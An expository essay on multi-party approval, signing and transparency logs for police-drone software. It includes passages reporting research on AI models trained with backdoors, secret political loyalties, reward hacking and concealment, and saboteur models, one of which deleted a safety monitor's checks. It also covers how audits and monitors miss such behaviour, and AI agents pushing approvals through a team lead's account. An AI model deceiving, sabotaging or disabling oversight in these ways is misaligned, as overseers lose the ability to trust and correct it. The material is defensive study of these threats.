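Sigstore's "three of five" rule means that three people must approve the keys of Sigstore's own services, but they don't approve the software that people sign with Sigstore. Alice signs her release alone, so an attacker who gets into her account can sign anything that users trust her to sign.

The table follows Sigstore's analysis of what an attacker could do with each part of the system.

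| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Alice's account | Sign as Alice |
| Her identity provider | Sign as anyone whose account is there |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone at all, until the root holders revoke its key |
| Rekor | Make signatures from expired certificates look valid; deny that genuine signatures exist |
| Three root keys | Replace Fulcio and Rekor, after which Sigstore's staff cannot recover control |

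If the police drones' manufacturer signed releases with Sigstore in its usual form, it would again rely on a single key holder, no matter how carefully Sigstore's five key holders guard the root.

### Requiring several approvals

The verifier can ask for more. One way is in-toto, an open format for recording who carried out each step in making a piece of software. A signed file called a layout lists the steps, the keys allowed to perform each one and the number of them that must agree. For the drones it might look like this, with short names in place of real key identifiers:

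```
{ "_type": "layout",
  "expires": "2027-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "keys": { ... },
  "steps": [
    { "name": "build",
      "pubkeys": ["maker", "inspectorate", "university"],
      "threshold": 2,
      "expected_products": [
        ["CREATE", "firmware.bin"], ["DISALLOW", "*"] ] },
    { "name": "approve",
      "pubkeys": ["a1", "b2", "c3", "d4", "e5"],
      "threshold": 3,
      "expected_materials": [
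        ["MATCH", "firmware.bin", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "build"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"] ] } ] }
```

Whoever performs a step signs a small file, called a link, that lists the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The verifier requires two build links from different organisations, with matching hashes. It then requires links from three of the five key holders, all for the binary that was built. If an intruder in the manufacturer's build system altered the binary, as happened at SolarWinds, it would not match the other organisation's, and the check would fail. This works only if two honest builds of the same source produce identical files, which takes some engineering.

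Whoever signs the layout can lower the thresholds in it, so the drones should get the layout through TUF, as a file that three of the five holders must sign.

A related tool, gittuf, applies rules of this kind to source code. It can require, say, two of three named people to approve each change to the main version of a program, and anyone with a copy of the code and its records can check that they did. Gittuf covers an earlier stage than in-toto's approval step, and a drone that receives only the binary cannot use gittuf.

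These tools normally list public keys, but they can also list identities. In Sigstore's TUF code, a "key" can consist of an email address and a login provider. An early policy format for Cosign gave each role a numeric threshold. gittuf also accepts Sigstore identities.

A threshold of identities can be met without that many people agreeing, though. If all five holders log in through the interior ministry's server, its administrator can log in as any three of them. Even with five separate providers, whoever controls Fulcio can issue certificates in all five names. Identities also may not correspond to people. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial software startup whose rules required an account other than the author's to approve each code change. AI agents ran a script that checked whether the automated tests had passed and, if so, submitted the approval through the team lead's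 account. This satisfied the rule, but the approval didn't show that the lead had looked at anything. Administrators also switched the rule off while individual changes went through during its first week.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates make sense for thousands of volunteers who would otherwise lose their keys or not sign at all. Five organisations that approve software for armed drones can each be expected to look after an HSM, so they would do better to sign with their own keys and use only Sigstore's log, Rekor. Rekor can run by itself and accept other kinds of key.

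### What the log can prove

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it. In a log with eight entries whose hashes are H1 to H8, hashing H1 and H2 together gives H12, hashing H12 and H34 gives H1234, and hashing H1234 and H5678 gives a single hash for the whole log, called the tree head. The log's operator signs the tree head.

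An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies H4, H12 and H5678. The drone hashes entry 3 itself and combines the result with H4 to get H34. It then combines H34 with H12 to get H1234, and H1234 with H5678 to get the head. If this matches the signed head, entry 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

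A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose an inspector saved the head, H1234, when the log had four entries. To prove that the present log extends the old one, the operator supplies H5678, and the inspector combines the two hashes to get the present head. If the operator had altered or deleted entry 3, H1234 and H5678 would not combine to give the present head.

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs and showing the drones one that contains the malicious update and the inspectors one that omits it. Each log is internally consistent, so neither group notices the deception unless they compare log heads.

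### Witnesses

The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the tree head too. Each witness stores the last head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) suggests that witnesses also check that the stated time is roughly right and that entries are numbered in order. Witnesses don't evaluate what the entries contain, so a computer can do these checks in seconds.

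An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories. If the drone requires signatures from q of w witnesses, an operator showing two histories needs at least 2q − w dishonest witnesses to sign both. With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, the operator needs three. With a quorum of four, one is enough, because the operator can split the six honest witnesses into two groups of three and show each group a different history. But raising the quorum also makes the system easier to stall, as it does with key holders.

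Sigstore added witnessing late. It promised the feature "soon" when it launched Rekor v2 in October 2025, and Sigstore's *Releases* lists it in version 2.0.1, released on 10 November. Witnesses protect only verifiers that require their signatures, so a drone maker should test whether the drone rejects an update that lacks them.

Sigstore also has the algorithm problem described earlier, because it was built around one elliptic-curve signature method, ECDSA with the P-256 curve. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work to let it use others. If someone learned to compute private keys from public ones, they could forge Fulcio's certificates, Rekor's heads and probably the witnesses' signatures. But the tree depends only on SHA-256, so anyone who had saved a genuine head before the break could still prove which signatures were in the log by then.

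### A secret update for one target

In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign firmware that would remove security features from an iPhone that the FBI wanted to unlock. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. If Apple had complied, outsiders might not have known, because the firmware's signature would have been valid like any other Apple signature.

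*Contour* (2017) uses this case to argue for binary transparency, the practice of logging every version of a program so that everyone can see which versions exist. Suppose a faction persuades three of the five holders to sign a special version for forty drones. If the drones refuse unlogged software, the faction must log the version's hash. The other two holders then see a release that nobody told them about. They can't tell from the hash what the software does, but they can demand the file.

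Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if no outsiders monitor the logs, and says that Fulcio doesn't monitor its own logs. Sigstore provides a program that watches for signatures in a given name, so Alice can be alerted to any she didn't make. This helps against theft, but a holder who signed willingly or under threat will not raise the alarm, so the holders need to watch each other's entries as well as their own.

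*Contour* also explains why the device must check the log before it installs anything. Many schemes let devices compare their records afterwards, but an attacker who controls a device's connection can block the comparison, and the malicious update can contain code that disables it. So the drone should refuse any update without an inclusion proof and signatures from enough witnesses. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* similarly says that one of the company's software projects logs its signatures so that nobody can make one and then hide it.

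Even then, the log only helps people detect a bad release. The forty drones could install the faction's version a minute after it appeared, and the inspectorate would read about it the next morning. The drones could instead wait until a version's log entry is, say, three days old by the witnesses' timestamps. Like any delay, this helps only if somebody can block the update in time, and it also holds back urgent repairs by three days.

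A log of releases would also miss an attack that Uptane's design leaves open, in which the director assigns an approved but unsuitable version to a few drones. That version is already in the log, so no new entry appears. To expose the attack, the police would also have to log the director's instructions to each drone. This is practical because logging needs no human approval. The police could log changes to system prompts, alert settings and watch lists several times a day, which is too often for five key holders to approve each one.

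### Logs for secret systems

Armed forces are unlikely to put all this on a public website. Rekor stores the hash of a file, not the file itself, but the entries still show who signs, how often and when. A burst of drone updates might suggest that an operation is coming. A hash can also reveal a file's contents if they are easy to guess. Someone who had last week's watch list could add one name at a time and hash each result until one matched this week's entry. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

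Organisations can run all of Sigstore privately. Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* suggests that a company might keep a private log for internal builds and use the public one for finished releases. Petrov (2026) describes a closed installation that works without the public service, with its own Fulcio, Rekor and TUF server and an in-house code server as the identity provider. But if one organisation runs every part and nobody else keeps copies of the log's heads, that organisation can rewrite the log and present the result as the original.

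A closed log can keep much of the benefit if the witnesses and readers come from different branches of government. For the drones, a court, a parliamentary committee, the national audit office and the inspectorate could each run a witness and read every entry. The drones would refuse software without enough of the witnesses' signatures. The readers would need the right to see the file behind any hash, staff able to examine it, and permission to tell someone outside the ministry what they found, since secrecy law could otherwise forbid it.

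The ministry could also publish the tree head every day. A head is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries, but once newspapers and foreign universities have copies, no one can rewrite the entries it covers without being detected when the log is checked. A court that opened the log five years later could check that it was complete up to each published head. Publishing the heads would not alert the public to a malicious update at the time. Only a few dozen cleared officials could read a closed log and raise the alarm, and a faction can appoint, frighten or dismiss them far more easily than it can silence everyone who might read a public log.

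Drones without an internet connection can still verify an update, because the signature, certificate, inclusion proof and witnesses' signatures can travel with it on a USB stick. *How to verify container signatures in disconnected OpenShift* (Ahmad, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a Red Hat tool that copies software packages and their Sigstore signatures together onto isolated networks.

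### AI models and defence software

Sigstore has spread quickly since 2024. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists the Python package repository PyPI (November 2024) and the Java package repository Maven Central (January 2025) among its users. PyPI has therefore adopted Sigstore but has not yet carried out its plan for TUF. The list also includes NVIDIA, which began signing AI models in NGC, its catalogue of AI software, in July 2025.

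A large model comes as many files, often hundreds of gigabytes in total. Model-signing tools hash each file and sign a list of the hashes. A police force can use the signature to check which account published the model and whether the files are intact, but not whether the model is safe to use.

The clearest sign of defence interest comes from Platform One, a US Air Force programme that supplies software tools to the American military. Its Iron Bank stores approved containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. *Spike*, an undated Platform One planning note, proposes signing these containers with Cosign under a single certificate, preferably one issued by the Department of Defense, and keeping the key in a cloud service or similar store. Under this plan, Platform One would use neither the public Rekor log nor a Rekor log of its own. The note doesn't establish what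 Platform One later deployed.

That plan uses Sigstore's signing program without the log, so anyone able to use the one key could sign a container without leaving a record that outsiders could check. A user, runyontr, had asked for somewhat more in *Artifact Signing*, a page from the same programme. The request was for a way to verify separately that Iron Bank's own systems built a container and that a named party approved it, including on networks cut off from the internet. Two signatures, one for building and one for approval, would meet that request, and in-toto could then require the approval to come from someone outside Platform One.

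## Checking what is being approved

A log entry can prove that three key holders signed a file, but all three may have misunderstood what the file does. An attacker who controls what the holders see can get a malicious update signed without stealing a key or bribing anyone. Raising the threshold won't help if every holder relies on the same screen, binary or test report.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. The wallet was a program on Ethereum supplied by Safe{Wallet}. According to NCC Group, a security company, at least three people had to sign each transaction.

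On 21 February, Bybit's staff set out to make a routine transfer to another of its wallets. Safe's website showed the signers the transaction and passed it to their signing devices. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's summary of a livestream he gave two hours after the theft, he had checked that the web address was Safe's, and the page showed the right destination. But the data that reached his Ledger, a hardware device that holds a private key, was different, and he did not check it on the Ledger's screen before he signed.

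A Safe wallet consists of a small program that holds the money and a second program that contains the rules, including the threshold. The first program stores the address of the second. The transaction that the signers approved made the first program run the attackers' code as if it were its own, and that code replaced the stored address with the address of a malicious program. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, and the attackers emptied it. Communications of the ACM puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The equivalent for the police drones would be three key holders signing a new list of keys that they believed was a bug fix.

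Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the hack to the altered interface that all the signers used and to the limits of blind signing. For a complicated transaction, a hardware device often shows little more than a hash or raw data. Checking the device would have helped only a signer who had worked out the correct value on a separate computer.

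The intruders reached the website through a Safe developer's computer. The script they planted on the site specifically targeted Bybit, according to an interim investigation described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). They removed it about two minutes after the theft. NUS FinTech Lab notes that the FBI confirmed North Korea's involvement and that investigators blamed the Lazarus Group, the hackers behind the Ronin theft. The thieves had to gain control of five keys at Ronin but controlled none at Bybit, where the wallet counted the signatures correctly.

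### Drift and Binance in 2026

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that industry experts suspected North Korea again. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve an action. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over administrative control.

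The signers did not see the effect straight away. A Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. BlockSec, which published its analysis before Drift had published a full account, found that the attacker held the signed instructions until a chosen moment and then took control with two quick transactions.

The lesson of Drift is the same as that of Bybit, though Drift had a lower threshold and a longer delay between signing and use. Each approval for the police drones should therefore expire within days, so that nobody can keep signatures to use later.

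The much larger theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October is a looser parallel, because there was no panel of people to deceive. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, written the next day, puts the loss at about $6.3 billion and says that most of the money left in about twenty minutes. The wallets concerned pay out customers' withdrawals around the clock without a person approving each one. Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote, and nobody stole its keys. A police force that replaced its five key holders with five servers, each signing any request in the right format, would be open to the same kind of attack.

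### Reading and rebuilding ordinary code

With ordinary software, the key holders can learn a lot about what they are signing by having engineers read the source code and checking that the binary was built from it.

Reviewers normally read only what has changed since the last version they approved. If the new drone firmware changes 6,000 lines and a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour, one review takes 20 hours. Two readers from different organisations are better than one, though both can miss a well-hidden flaw.

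The attack on xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, shows how well a flaw can be hidden. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the program's maintainer, then released versions containing a backdoor in early 2024. He disguised most of the malicious code as test data, which people rarely read, and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second too long.

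Reading the source is of little use if the binary comes from something else, as SolarWinds' customers discovered. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. Several parties can then build the software separately and sign only if their hashes agree. Suppose three organisations build two versions of the drone firmware:

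| Builder | Hash of version 4.1 | Hash of version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 9f3c…e1 | 71aa…08 |
| Inspectorate | 9f3c…e1 | c05d…7b |
| University laboratory | 9f3c…e1 | c05d…7b |

All three can sign version 4.1, but nobody should sign version 4.2 until someone has explained the difference. It may be harmless, since compilers often write the build time into the file or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. It may also mean an intruder has got into the manufacturer's build system. A tool such as diffoscope can show which parts of the two files differ, which is usually enough to identify the cause.

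If the hashes differ, the builders shouldn't simply accept the one that most of them got. The inspectorate and the laboratory may agree because both downloaded the same tampered compiler, while the manufacturer has the clean copy. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a secret flaw into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, with no trace in any source code. Builders should get their compilers from different places where they can. They should also start from the repository that the reviewers read, because three builders who all started from the doctored xz package could have got matching hashes.

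A large part of open-source software already builds reproducibly. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from versions of nixpkgs, a large software collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% came out identical, depending on the date, and the trend was upward. Build dates in the files caused about 15% of the failures. Debian, another large collection, has reported more than 90% in its own tests for years. Comparable figures for commercial firmware are hard to find, so the police would have to make reproducible builds a condition of the contract.

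### What a hash shows about an AI model

Three organisations can also compare hashes of a model's weights to check that they all have the same file. But the weights are billions of numbers produced by training, with no readable source to inspect, so matching hashes show only that the file hasn't changed since it was first hashed. The model could already have been disloyal at that point.

Repeating the training is rarely practical. For a large language model, it would cost as much as the original run, and the result would probably differ. Computers round off as they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 in standard arithmetic, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Chips that split a sum between them may add the parts in a different order each time, and the differences grow over a long training run. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.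 The inspectorate might be able to repeat the training exactly for the drones' small face-matching model.

Even if all three builders reproduced the weights exactly, that would prove only that the stated data and code produce those weights. If someone had slipped a few hundred poisoned examples into the data, all three would get the same poisoned model, with matching hashes.

One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that a fixed trigger, such as an odd phrase, produces a fixed response. A model may also have a hidden objective, which is a goal it acquired in training and does not reveal. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours one person or group. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes it as covertly advancing the interests of a specific principal while appearing to operate normally. For example, a language model at police headquarters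 might give sound advice about every demonstration except those against the interior minister, where it exaggerates the danger and recommends more force. An inspector who tested it only on ordinary burglaries would not detect this.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a model with a secret goal, and four other teams had three days to discover it.

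The goal concerned how companies train chatbots. A second AI system, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers made up 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained their model on invented documents describing them. The model learned to exploit the flaws, including ones it had encountered only in those documents. The researchers then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

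Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of unusual prompts, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but later results on the same kind of model also suggest that access matters. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a Llama version of the model as a benchmark, reports that standard techniques detect the behaviour 0% of the time.

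The most systematic comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways, producing 56 models. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model, with a different set of tools each time, and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

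The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another AI system write a wide range of opening texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that looked inside the model helped with some of the easier cases but did worse overall. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 22.2% across tools when the researchers had taught the behaviour through example conversations and penalized confessions. A faction would presumably choose the training method that is hardest to detect.

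Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the open model Qwen to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views of a certain kind. The three main models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of those involving a different politician.

The auditors then tried five standard techniques with increasing knowledge of what they were looking for. They detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what triggered it. Once they knew which politician it favoured, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and many still failed completely.

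An auditor could test every suspect, but with 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 200,000 conversations. The police have one advantage because only a few people, including the minister, might plausibly want a disloyal police force.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI system rate 100 random training conversations from each of several mixtures. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most worrying were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, it gave three conversations its top rating, and one of them was poisoned. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker may be able to write training data that looks harmless.

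Poisoned documents may also make up a much smaller share of a real training set. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set has 10 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one. The key holders therefore need the whole training set so their software can scan all of it.

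### When the summary hides the evidence

Key holders are busy, and most will want a summary of the tests. An experiment at Anthropic shows what can go wrong. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who didn't know which was which, had two hours and the output of an automated auditor, including about 2,100 test transcripts.

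He identified all five correctly. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by deleting everything the monitor was supposed to look for. He estimated a more than 97% chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company.

The automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which contained some milder misbehaviour. A key holder who read only the overall report would have approved those two. All three were easy cases, because nobody had trained them to hide.

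People are also better than machines at spotting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concludes that automated auditors have severe limitations and that detection "is still best performed by humans". That was a year ago, and the gap may be narrowing as automated auditors improve.

### What interpretability can support

Looking inside a model might reveal a secret loyalty that conversations miss. Anthropic has one of the largest teams working on this. Writing for the team in December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are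 more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey also explains that the work is urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their words may catch less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute gives a similar warning and adds that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood.

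A key holder therefore has good reason to refuse to sign if an interpretability tool finds what looks like a loyalty to the minister and further tests support the finding. But the holder learns fairly little if the tool finds nothing.

### What each signer should receive

The findings above suggest a minimum package for every key holder, delivered directly and not through one of the others:

- The weights, both of the new model and of the version it replaces. Holders can then run their own tests and compare the two from the inside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training, and worked out the subject of that training much better than by questioning the model.
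- The training record, including the data, the code, the order of the training stages, and who could change each of them. If the vendor built on somebody else's model, the record should go back to that model, or state plainly where it stops.
- A full list of changes since the last approved version, with a reason for each. For ordinary code this means the source and the instructions for rebuilding it.
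- Test results from the holder's own testers, with the worst transcripts attached. They should run the model with the prompts and settings that the police will use, since these lie outside the signed file and can change how it behaves.
- Enough time to use all this, and the right to ask for more. The teams of 2025 had three days to examine one model with a single planted goal. Two or three weeks seems a more realistic minimum for a new model on which lives depend.

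Developers have already given outsiders some of this. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025 and says the information it received included test results, the findings of the company's alignment audit, internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The key holders' package should include interviews too, because an engineer may mention something that nobody put in a report.

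The testers also should not all depend on the same AI system. If all five holders ask the vendor's chatbot to audit the vendor's new model, they share a single point of failure, as Bybit's signers did when they all relied on one website.

### Test separately, then compare

Suppose each of the five holders has a team with a 58% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the best rate in *AuditBench*, and that the teams' chances are independent. Blocking the update takes three refusals. If each holder decides on its own team's findings alone, the chance of blocking the update is only 65%, because at least three teams must find the problem. If the holders share their findings before anyone signs, and one well-documented discovery is enough to persuade the others, the chance rises to 99%. With the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, the figures are 8% and 71%.

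Real teams would do worse, because different teams' tools will often miss the same loyalty. Sharing results would still work much better than deciding alone. The holders should therefore test separately, so that one team's assumptions don't spread to the rest, and then exchange full results before the signing date. A faction that controlled one holder could see the others' findings, but the other holders would still know what they had found.

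### Cost, secrecy and routine

Five teams of four people working for two weeks use 40 person-weeks on each release. With a new model every month, that comes to 480 person-weeks a year, or about ten full-time staff, plus computing time. An armed force can afford this, but it is a burden for a university laboratory. The holders can save money by having only three of the five run full tests, because any group of three that could approve an update would still include at least one holder that had tested the model. They can save more by approving fewer new models. A small code fix with matching builds needs much less work.

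Secrecy is harder to deal with because the vendor will worry about losing its weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the police will not want their training data passed around. The testers could work on a protected computer that the vendor can't alter and from which nobody can copy the weights. But if the vendor runs the computer, it could show them a different model, so the testers need to hash the weights on equipment they trust and check that the update contains the same hash. Anthropic gave METR's reviewers an unredacted report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and the published review discusses what the public version left out. A court or legislative committee could similarly ask each holder for a short public statement on whether it saw everything it requested.

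The greatest danger may be that the holders get bored with checking. After forty harmless updates, they will start to expect the next one to be harmless too, and the manufacturer will complain about the wait. The holders' testers will run the same scripts, and somebody will suggest a standard form. A faction can wait for this to happen, as the attacker behind xz waited two years.

To counter this, the holders could have a separate body slip a model with a known secret loyalty into the review once or twice a year, as Anthropic's researchers did with their saboteurs. Each holder would have to give a written verdict before learning whether the release was real. Signing would begin only after that, so the planted model could never collect valid signatures. The results would show which holders are still checking the releases and how often reviewers catch a disloyal model, which nobody has yet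 measured for police or military AI.

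## Handling lost keys, deadlock and emergencies

A threshold scheme has to keep working when even careful reviewers lose keys, fall ill or quarrel. It also needs a way to send out urgent fixes without making it easier for a faction to get its own update onto the drones.

### Replacing a lost or stolen key

If one of five holders loses a key under a 3-of-5 rule, approval becomes harder because any two of the other four can block an update, where it used to take three. A thief who copies one key needs only two more to forge an approval. A missing smart card can cause both problems, since its holder can no longer sign and whoever has the card may be able to.

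TUF handles both in the same way: the root holders sign a new root file that leaves the key out. Removing the key is urgent, but choosing a successor usually isn't, because the other four can still approve updates. For the police drones, the procedure could be:

1. The holder tells every other holder at once. They treat the key as stolen unless somebody saw it destroyed.
2. Three of the other four sign a root file without the key. If the key had signed the current targets file, they sign that file again too, because the drones will no longer count the old signature.
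3. The inspectorate searches the transparency log for anything the key signed after its holder last had it.
4. The body that appointed the old holder names a successor and gives 30 days' public notice.
5. The successor generates a key on a new HSM. Three existing holders sign a root file that adds it, and the successor signs as well, to show that the key works.
6. The police check which drones have the new root file, including those in storage.

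The notice in step 4 guards against a faction that arranges for a key to go missing so that it can pick the next holder.

| Root keys affected, out of five | Can the holders repair the drones remotely? |
|---|---|
| One or two lost | Yes, the others sign a new root file |
| One or two stolen | Yes, in the same way, if the new file can reach the drones |
| Three or more lost | No. Updates continue only until the root file expires, usually within a year |
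| Three or more stolen | No. The thief can sign a root file that shuts out the real holders |

The root holders can replace all the other roles' keys remotely. Foundries.io's manual *Offline Factory TUF Keys* says customers can replace a lost targets key as long as they still have the root key. But replacing stolen targets keys doesn't remove malicious software that the thief has already installed.

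If three root keys are lost, the targets holders can, as a last resort, approve an update that writes a new root file into each drone while the current root file is still valid. This works only if an update can overwrite the drone's list of keys. Locking the list prevents this recovery, but it also keeps a faction from doing the same thing. For armed drones, the lock is probably worth the risk of a recall.

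If three are stolen, The Update Framework (TUF) advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and its specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". Xu (2023) described the consequences for a carmaker in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, posted to TUF's mailing list. If a thief signs a fourth root file and the cars accept it, the maker's own fourth file comes too late, because the cars already have one with that number. The cars also reject the maker's fifth file because the thief's keys haven't signed it, so the maker has to recall every car.

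Xu proposed wiping the cars' stored root files and restarting the chain from the first one. Justin Cappos, one of TUF's creators, replied that the cars would then have to trust the first set of keys forever. If a faulty program had generated those keys, as once happened in Debian, anyone could recreate them and attack the whole fleet.

A police force could manage a recall more easily. If resetting a drone takes half an hour, five technicians can reset 500 in a little over six working days. An inspector should watch the resets, because the technicians choose which keys to install.

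Lost keys are much easier to handle when the loss is noticed early. Cappos says that most organisations have about five root keys with a threshold of two or three, and use or replace them roughly every six months, mainly to make sure that none has gone missing. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing a key. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that three or more of the five keys are gone is about 8%. With a check and prompt replacement every six months, the chance of that happening over the same five years falls to about 0.16%.

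Key holders can first check their keys at the ceremony. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* describes a tool that requires every root key holder to use their key during setup, even if only two of five will have to sign later changes. Planned key replacements also need preparation. Microsoft planned to replace a root key of its update service for connected devices on 26 August 2025, but later changed the schedule.

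### The cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptography, could not obtain the result of its 2025 election because one key was missing. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts each vote.

Three trustees each held part of the key material for decrypting the result. The system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could work out the result, or how individuals had voted, by themselves. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the votes, so the association declared the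 election void.

Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the rerun was due to last from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also promised clearer written procedures and lowered the threshold to 2 of 3. The rerun seems to have worked, since a copy of IACR's board page lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028.

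The new 2-of-3 threshold lets two trustees collude, which the original 3-of-3 rule prevented. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed this, and one suggested 3 of 5 instead. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% for 2 of 3 and 0.1% for 3 of 5. The 3-of-5 rule fails less often than 2 of 3 and still requires three people to collude, so it is the better choice if the association can find five reliable trustees.

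The association could ask its members to vote again, which would take a month. If too many root keys for the police drones are lost, somebody has to visit every drone.

### When holders refuse to sign

Holders can also cause the same deadlock on purpose. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three form a blocking group. They can refuse to approve a security patch, leaving a known vulnerability unfixed. If they refuse to renew a targets file before it expires, the drones will then reject even updates that all seven holders approved earlier.

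The manufacturer has three main choices for what the drone itself does once its metadata expires:

| What the drone does | Whom this favours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working on the old software | Whoever likes the present version, and attackers who know its flaws | Three corrupt holders can keep a malicious version in service |
| Stops | The blocking group, and anyone who can cut the drones off from updates | Three holders, or a jammer, can ground the fleet |
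| Falls back to a restricted mode | People who might be harmed by the drone's riskier functions | A mistake in the restricted mode is hard to fix |

If approval for the drones' software lasts a week, three honest holders can ground the fleet within a week of a coup by declining to renew it. Stopping the drones this way requires no order that the faction could intercept. But the coup may be over in two days, and a faction that can set the drones' clocks back can postpone the expiry. A faction that controlled three holders could also ground the drones of a police force that was resisting it.

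A restricted mode is usually the better compromise for police drones. A human pilot could still fly one to search for a missing child, but the drone would not match faces, follow people by itself or use a weapon. The boot code has to enforce these limits, because otherwise an update could remove them in advance. An army at war would be less willing to accept such limits. Its air-defence systems might keep their weapons but fire only when a person approves each shot.

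### The approval rules proposed for AI chips

Expiry and approval can have different thresholds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, worked out such a scheme for flexHEG, the proposed AI chips that accept new rules only from parties named in advance. Here the parties are major states or groups of states that want to limit one another's AI development. The basic version has three rules:

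- Every approver must sign a change to the chips' rules.
- Each update states how long it will last, for example three months. After that the chip locks down unless it has received a newer one.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

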